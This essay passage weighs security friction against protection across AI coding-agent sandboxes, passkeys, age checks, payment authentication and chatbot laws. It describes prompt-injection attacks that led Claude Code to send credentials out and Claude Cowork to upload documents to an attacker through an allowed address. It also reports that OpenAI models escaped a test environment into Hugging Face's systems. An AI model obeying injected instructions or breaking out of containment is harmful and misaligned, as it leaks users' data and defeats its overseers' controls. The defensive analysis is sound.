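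Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic gives no matching figure for harm. The code editor Zed now sandboxes its agent's commands by default. If the agent needs more access, it has to request a specific privilege and give a reason, so the user has more to judge by than a raw command.

A sandbox can stop harm that a classifier cannot recognise. In a February 2026 security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that compares each action with the user's instructions would not flag this, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network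 access could have stopped it.

The limits have gaps too. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could connect only to approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic has since blocked this route.

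Users also have to maintain a sandbox, because each new tool or server needs its own exception. Companies found that Cowork's isolation kept out the security software that monitors their computers. The built-in sandbox in Claude Code restricts only shell commands, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code's file tools and add-ons still run directly on the user's machine unless the user isolates the whole program.

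Cowork's sandbox is stricter than Claude Code's because its users are less likely to understand a shell command. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has chosen. This suits people who can't judge a permission prompt, since it gives them less flexibility but no more to read.

### Logging in with less effort

Two-factor authentication can also protect people with less work. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys, one kept by the website and the other on the user's device or in an account that links several devices. To log in, the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device uses its key to answer a challenge from the website. The device ties each key to one web address, so a fake bank site gets nothing it can use, whereas a person can type a code from a text message into a fake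 site.

Passkeys are a rare case in which the safer sign-in method also takes less effort. Google reported in 2023 that about 64% of passkey sign-in attempts succeeded, compared with 14% of password attempts. Successful sign-ins took an average of 15 seconds with a passkey and 30 with a password. Google promotes passkeys, and the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because some of the failed password attempts must have come from criminals and the first people to set up passkeys were probably more skilled than average.

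The difficulty shifts to recovering the account after someone loses their phone. If the website accepts a text message or an old email address as proof of identity, a thief can use the same route, so the account is only as safe as that fallback. Refusing these methods locks out some genuine owners.

Risk-based login uses the existing methods less often. The company compares each sign-in with the user's usual device, location and habits, and asks for a second proof only when something looks wrong. If someone signs in 200 times a year, twice from an unfamiliar device, and each check takes 20 seconds, checking only the unusual sign-ins would take 40 seconds a year instead of more than an hour. Checking less often would also avoid most of the failures that Google saw when it challenged people on familiar devices.

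Checking only unusual sign-ins protects users as well as checking every sign-in only if thieves' sign-ins look unusual. They don't when a criminal has infected the victim's own computer. The company also has to record where and how people sign in, so users save time but give up some personal data. Travellers and people who use a VPN are checked more often than other users.

### Asking at a better moment

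Some decisions still need a person, but a product can ask less often and in a form people can answer. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude may read files and run commands to explore, but normally cannot edit the project until the user approves a written plan. According to Anthropic, the user can then let Claude carry out the plan in auto mode, approve each edit by hand, or send the plan back with comments.

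A plan is easier to judge than a command, and it can also clarify what the user has permitted, which is what the classifier most often gets wrong. If the plan includes overwriting the shared copy of the code, the user can object before Claude does it. But users can't tell from a plan what a hidden script will do, and in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people accepted plans with planted errors even after answering extra questions about them. Plan review is therefore better for checking the goal than for checking security.

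Undo lets users act first and correct mistakes afterwards. Gmail can hold an email for up to 30 seconds after the user clicks "Send". If someone deletes 1,000 files in a year, ten of them by mistake, confirming every deletion at two seconds each takes 33 minutes, and a user who is used to the prompt may confirm the ten mistakes as well. Restoring ten files at 30 seconds each takes five minutes. Undo also relies on users noticing mistakes after they happen, which is much easier than predicting them.

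Undo fails when the user notices too late or when nothing can reverse the action. Wu and colleagues compared both kinds of undo for coding agents. YoloFS, an earlier research system, shows the agent a summary of what each command changed and leaves the agent to reverse any damage. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the tasks with harmful tools ended in harm, about half the rate with no safeguard. On the broader set of tasks, YoloFS did no better than no safeguard (21.2% against 19.7%), because an agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

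Caper discards bad changes before they take effect and keeps the network off while it checks. Harm fell to 7.8% on the tasks with harmful tools and 6.7% on the broader set. The check took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, and the user doesn't have to watch it. The comparison suggests that a product can rely on undo for changes to local files, but should check messages, payments and uploads before they leave the computer.

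Chrome's designers have reduced warnings by keeping track of which sites each user has visited. In October 2025 Google announced that, a year later, Chrome would by default ask before opening a public website without an encrypted connection. To avoid annoying people who regularly use such a site, Chrome asks only about sites that are new to the user or that they haven't visited recently. Google estimated that the median user would see fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users fewer than three. However, someone who has accepted an unencrypted site and keeps visiting it gets no warning if an attacker later starts tampering with the connection.

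### Proving age once

Each site with an age check makes people prove their age again, although they pass each age limit only once. With a reusable proof, a trusted organisation, such as a bank or government office, would check a person's age and issue a digitally signed statement that they are over 18. The person would store the statement on a phone or in a digital wallet. When a site requires proof of age, the phone would send the statement without the person's name or date of birth. The site would check the signature and let the person in.

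Ofcom has asked what operating systems and app stores could do to strengthen protection and reduce friction, and will publish a report on app stores by January 2027. The European Commission published a design for an app that lets people prove their age in July 2025, and EU countries are due to offer their citizens digital identity wallets by the end of 2026.

The early evidence from Britain is discouraging, since digital identity services accounted for only 2% of completed age checks on the pornography services Ofcom studied. Setup time may explain part of this. If a wallet takes three minutes to set up and five seconds to use, while a face check takes 40 seconds every time, the wallet saves time only from the sixth check onwards. Few people faced that many in the first months, and a site can remember someone who has already passed. The extra effort would be close to zero if people already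 had a wallet for other reasons or had proved their age when setting up their phone.

Reusing one proof of age also makes a single failure more serious. A 15-year-old who borrows a parent's unlocked phone could enter every site that accepts the proof, whereas face checks would have to fail on each site separately. The phone can require a fingerprint before it passes on the proof, which adds a little friction. People without a smartphone or an identity document would still need another method.

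Privacy depends on details that users can't easily see. If the site contacts the bank or government office that issued the proof for every check, the issuer could list the adult sites a person visits. A better design lets the site check the signature without contacting anyone and gives each site a different version of the proof, so sites can't compare their records. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, privacy promises did not persuade more people to complete an identity check, so better privacy may protect wallet users without attracting many more.

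### Objections to quieter safeguards

People can object to a prompt they see, but not to a check they don't know about, as developers pointed out when Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's hidden limits. Auto mode avoids the worst of this problem, because Claude receives a reason for each block and users can switch modes. In Vorwerck's account, Kunsman found the reasons for the blocks sensible. But a user who leaves an agent running overnight may never learn that it took a worse route because the classifier wrongly blocked a better one.

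Login checks are harder to explain safely, because thieves could use a bank's explanation of exactly why a sign-in looked suspicious. The bank can still tell customers that a check took place and let them appeal to a person.

Systems that rarely interrupt people also concentrate their mistakes on certain groups, as Fable 5's classifiers did with biologists and security specialists. By default, auto mode trusts only the project the user is working in, so it can block routine internal work. Anthropic tells organisations to prevent this by listing the servers and code repositories they trust. Suppose the overall false positive rate is 0.4%, but the rate is 0.2% for nine users in ten and 2.2% for the tenth. At 100 actions a day, most users would have an action wrongly blocked about once every five days, while the tenth would have about two blocked every day. Companies should therefore report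 how error rates vary among users as well as the average.

An attack that gets past a classifier for one user may also work against everyone else who relies on it, whereas hasty users make different mistakes from one another. This is a reason to combine a classifier with a sandbox, which fails in different ways.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised the objection about skill in 1983, when she pointed out that automating a control room leaves its operators with the rare, difficult problems and takes away the routine work that kept them in practice. Auto mode similarly asks the user to make a decision mainly after repeated blocks, when something may be wrong and the user hasn't followed the steps that led there.

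It is unclear how much skill people would lose, since someone who approves 97% of prompts may not be practising judgment anyway. According to Anthropic, experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This suggests that some of them supervise the agent by interrupting it instead of approving each step. Anthropic expects this kind of supervision to become harder as people run several agents at once.

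Companies could test users' ability to spot dangerous commands and train it at the same time. Airports do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. A coding tool could occasionally show a harmless imitation of a dangerous command and tell users afterwards whether they had spotted it. Companies could then compare the results of people who have spent a year in auto mode with those of people who have not. These tests would bring back a little friction, but far less than a prompt before every command.

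## Whether competition or law decides which friction stays

Less noticeable safeguards give users less reason to leave, but some protections still require people's time or personal data. The company rule predicts that companies will drop this friction when rivals do without it and outsiders bear the harm. It also predicts that a law covering every competitor will keep the friction in place. Both predictions depend on how many users leave, which companies rarely disclose.

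### How many users leave

In January 2026 Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, began to require a face scan or identity document from anyone who wanted to chat with other players. When some users got round the check, Roblox added continuous checks for signs of a wrong age, according to heise online's *Roblox*.

Roblox's daily users fell from 144 million at the end of 2025 to 132 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Outlook Respawn, *Roblox Bets on Safety and Adults Over User Volume*, 2026), a drop of 8%. Roblox then cut its forecast for 2026 bookings, the money players spend on the platform, from about $8.4 billion to $7.5 billion. It blamed the age checks (Quartz, 2026), and its shares fell almost 22% before the market opened. The new forecast implies growth of about 10% for the year, down from about 24%.

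These figures don't show how many people refused a scan and left. Roblox had also lost users to regional restrictions, and a company with a disappointing forecast may prefer to blame a child-safety measure. Some players probably stayed but spent less because they could no longer chat. In the quarter when the checks began, bookings were still 43% higher than a year earlier, so most of the loss was still only a forecast.

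Roblox has kept the checks and plans to extend them. Its $12 million settlement with Nevada can't explain this by itself. If a tenth of the lost bookings would have been profit, the checks would cost about $95 million a year, eight times the settlement. The company rule therefore implies that Roblox expects much larger legal penalties, or a bigger loss of business if parents stop trusting it.

The public evidence on chatbots is mostly complaints. Anthropic introduced limited identity checks for Claude in April 2026 and later changed its privacy policy to cover them. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* describes users as overwhelmingly opposed, but it bases this on an AI summary of one Reddit thread and gives no cancellation figures.

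How easily people can replace the product probably matters more than how much they dislike the check. Visitors to pornography sites could find one without age checks in seconds, and many did. A Roblox player who leaves can no longer play there with the friends who stay. Chatbot users are in between, since a rival can answer the same question immediately but doesn't have their past conversations.

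### Clauses about rivals' safeguards

Some AI companies' safety policies take competition into account. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has done this and judge that loosening its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

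Critics thought the clause invited lower standards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" (quoted in Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Other safety specialists praised OpenAI for publishing the framework voluntarily.

Other companies had already adopted similar provisions. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks compared their risks with those of other companies' models:

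| Company | How other companies' models affected its policy in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, and would then press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI | Might adjust safeguards, under the conditions above |
| Google DeepMind | Might lower security if public models with weaker security were about as capable |
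| Meta | Treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe could not happen without it |
| Microsoft | Considered what a model added to existing tools, including downloadable models |
| Amazon | Considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

These policies concern severe risks. OpenAI's clause covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves, not login steps or approval prompts. Safeguards against severe misuse can still affect ordinary users, though. Students with harmless questions also encountered Fable 5's biology classifiers.

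The reasoning behind the clauses is that one company's refusal prevents little if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the criminal knows about the less careful model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing by using both. The reasoning fails for harms that grow with the number of users. Suppose a system that detects distress prevents one serious crisis a year for every million users. If a company with 100 million users drops the system because a rival never had one, there will be about 100 more serious crises a year, however careless the rival is.

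Small concessions can also add up. If each of six companies in turn accepts a 5% increase in total risk as too small to matter, the risk ends up 34% higher.

### Whether companies have used the clauses

OpenAI promised to announce any use of its clause, but its announcements in the summer of 2026 described stricter safeguards. During internal tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model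 with critical hacking ability, which requires stronger safeguards.

Here OpenAI tightened its safeguards at its own expense while competing with rivals. But it did so because of its own security failure, and the change mostly burdened its researchers and computers, not its customers. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a company would keep friction that its users dislike.

Anthropic conceded more directly to competition in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't make its models acceptably safe. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Yet Anthropic weakened its promise because of what rivals might do. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones set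 the pace, "has not yet arisen".

According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's old policy promised strong future safeguards but allowed the company to lower them if rivals were lax. The new policy promises less, and Anthropic will add the strongest safeguards only if rivals do so or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They still prefer the new policy to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept, and they note that the change weakened none of Anthropic's existing safeguards.

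The new policy also contains commitments that don't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic will keep classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons and are at least as robust as its first generation, so competition alone shouldn't remove Fable's biology fallbacks. Fable's cybersecurity fallbacks have less protection because the February rewrite removed the policy's references to cyber operations.

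A company can also loosen its standards without citing a rival. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on one test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the rule didn't apply to coding models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concludes that company frameworks "have weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers.

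### When every bank must ask

The European Union's rules on online payments prevent companies from competing by dropping a check. The second Payment Services Directive introduced strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs of the customer's identity from different categories: something the customer knows, such as a password; something the customer has, such as a phone; or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. Approval of an online payment must also apply only to a specific amount and recipient, so a thief can't reuse it for another purchase.

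A shop would have little reason to add such a check if its competitors did not. Suppose it makes €20 on each €100 sale and the extra step causes 1% of buyers to give up. The check costs the shop an average of 20 cents per attempted sale. In the first half of 2023, fraud took 0.031% of the value of card payments, according to The Paypers, or about 3 cents per €100. That average includes in-person payments, and the rate for online purchases is higher, but it would have to be more than six times the average for the check to pay for itself. When every shop has the check, a buyer who gives up at one will meet it again at the next, so shops recover some of the lost sales.

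Businesses expected heavy losses at first. A study commissioned by the payment company Stripe forecast that European businesses would lose €57 billion in the first year. Stripe sells software that handles these checks, so it stood to gain from the warning. The forecast is hard to compare with what happened because enforcement was delayed. The rule took effect in September 2019, but regulators allowed until the end of 2020 to apply it to online card payments, and Britain allowed until March 2022. By then the pandemic had changed how people shopped.

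The fraud figures give the rule qualified support. Card payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those without it. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) reports that card fraud was 17 times higher for some cross-border payments. Recipients outside Europe often don't have to support strong authentication, but they may also attract more fraud for other reasons, so the whole gap can't be attributed to authentication.

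Fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments from 2022 to 2024, but because the rule was already in force, the steady rate doesn't show how much fraud the rule prevented. Losses rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025). Fraud in credit transfers, which send money directly from a payer's bank account, rose by 24% to €2.5 billion, while card fraud rose by 4% to €1.3 billion, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

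The growth reflects a different kind of crime. Criminals increasingly persuade people to make the payment themselves, for example by pretending to be their bank. The victim passes the authentication check because they are the account holder. Payment Expert (2025) calls credit transfers the rule's blind spot. Asking for another code wouldn't help these victims, but warning them that the recipient's account looks suspicious might.

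The rule also lets companies earn exemptions from friction. They can skip the check for many online payments under €30, for regular payments of the same amount to the same recipient, and for recipients the customer has marked as trusted. For larger card payments, they can skip it if their automated analysis finds the payment low-risk and their own fraud rate is low enough:

| Online card payment of up to | Highest fraud rate at which the provider may skip the check |
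|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% |
| €250 | 0.06% |
| €500 | 0.01% |

A payment provider with better fraud detection can therefore offer an easier checkout. The law still lets providers compete by reducing friction, but only if they keep fraud low. A&O Shearman reports that criminals may be exploiting the exemptions, so regulators have to keep measuring fraud among payments that skip the check.

### Laws on companion chatbots

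Laws on AI products have begun with requirements that cost companies much less. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can sustain a humanlike relationship over many conversations. The law firm ZwillGen believes the definition is meant to include most general-purpose chatbots. The law exempts products used only for purposes such as customer service, research or productivity, as Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period* explains.

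Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes the main duties. A company must clearly disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, warn that companion chatbots may not suit minors, and have procedures for conversations about suicide. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

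New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to remind users, adults as well as children, that the companion isn't human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours while it continues. Companies must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services.

Few people are likely to chat long enough to see the three-hour reminders. A teenager who chats for two hours before dinner and two hours afterwards might see none, depending on whether the company counts this as one conversation. Users who see them regularly will probably learn to ignore them. ChatGPT also had break reminders before either law took effect, so the reminder requirement may have changed little for its users. The crisis procedures may matter more, because they respond to what a user writes instead of interrupting everyone on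 a timer.

New York's attorney general enforces that state's law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's law lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation plus legal fees, according to National Law Review. If 10,000 users each won that amount for one violation, the company would owe $10 million before legal fees.

Most of the early legal pressure on chatbot companies came through other channels. Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* lists wrongful-death and product-liability lawsuits, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and a letter from 42 attorneys general about "sycophantic and delusional" answers. Companies don't have to send California their first annual safety reports until July 2027, so there is little public evidence on how well they comply or whether users behave differently.

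Later proposals would make such duties easier to verify. In 2026 California legislators introduced SB 1119 and a companion bill, AB 2023, to protect children who use chatbots. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 1119 describes annual independent audits and reporting by the attorney general. Legislators in at least seven other states have introduced chatbot bills.

Meta's settlement with the states shows how specific such duties can be. *Amid legal battles, social media companies are trying harder to know which* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to regular outside audits of its age checks and to targets for how often they misclassify minors as adults. If Meta removes a user for being under 13, it must also check the ages of that user's friends. A company could satisfy a reminder law with a message that nobody reads, but to meet an error target it has to change which users it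 identifies as minors.

### Where competition helps and where it doesn't

The strongest argument that competition rewards safety is that business customers bear the losses when a coding agent goes wrong and can afford to switch to a safer one. Williams and colleagues add that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and talented staff, and can limit the damage after an accident.

Liability strengthens this case. A company that recognises a danger, adds a safeguard and later weakens it to match a rival will struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. It also cannot always escape liability by arguing that the rival would have caused the harm anyway. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who was exposed to asbestos at several mines. Some courts would hold every mine owner liable, even though any two exposures were enough to cause the disease.

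The argument that competition erodes safety is strongest for safeguards that inconvenience users daily but protect other people, such as fraud victims. An honest customer who is wrongly blocked can switch to a rival that answers, but the victims have no subscription they could cancel in protest if the safeguard were removed. Investors also add pressure, as they did when Roblox cut its forecast.

| Safeguard | Who bears most of the harm without it | What is most likely to keep it |
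|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and action classifiers in coding agents | The customer | Competition for business customers |
| Second login step for payments | Banks, shops and customers | Law, and the companies' own losses |
| Stricter models for users in distress | The user | Lawsuits |
| Age checks | Children, while adults face much of the friction | Law and settlements |
| Refusals to help with fraud | Strangers | Law, or a company's voluntary policy |
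| Blocks on weapons research | The public | Government pressure and voluntary policy |

The table gives the most likely influence, but several usually act together. For example, Roblox's age checks protect its reputation with parents as well as its position in court.

### Models that people run themselves

Minimum legal requirements can't fully cover downloadable models, which people can use instead of commercial chatbots. SB 243 applies to anyone who makes a covered chatbot available to users, as Bass, Berry & Sims points out, so a website that offers a companion based on a free downloaded model has the same duties as the developer of a commercial one. But someone who runs the model on their own computer has no operator to send them reminders, and can modify the model to remove its refusals.

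Switching to a downloadable model takes effort, though. The user needs a suitable computer, has to install the software and may get worse answers. Williams and colleagues list this effort among the reasons why a criminal may not move from a commercial chatbot to a downloadable one. The same effort will deter a lonely teenager or a curious adult much more than a determined criminal. Laws that require friction can therefore protect most vulnerable users even if they don't cover downloadable models, but they will be less effective against people who plan to cause harm.

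Governments could close part of the gap by regulating the services that run large models for people without the necessary hardware. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments impose security requirements on these hosts, as well as on developers, businesses that offer AI products, and users. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such rules because many hosts offer cheaper alternatives to its models. Requirements on hosts would still not cover smaller models that run on an ordinary laptop, and those will become more capable.
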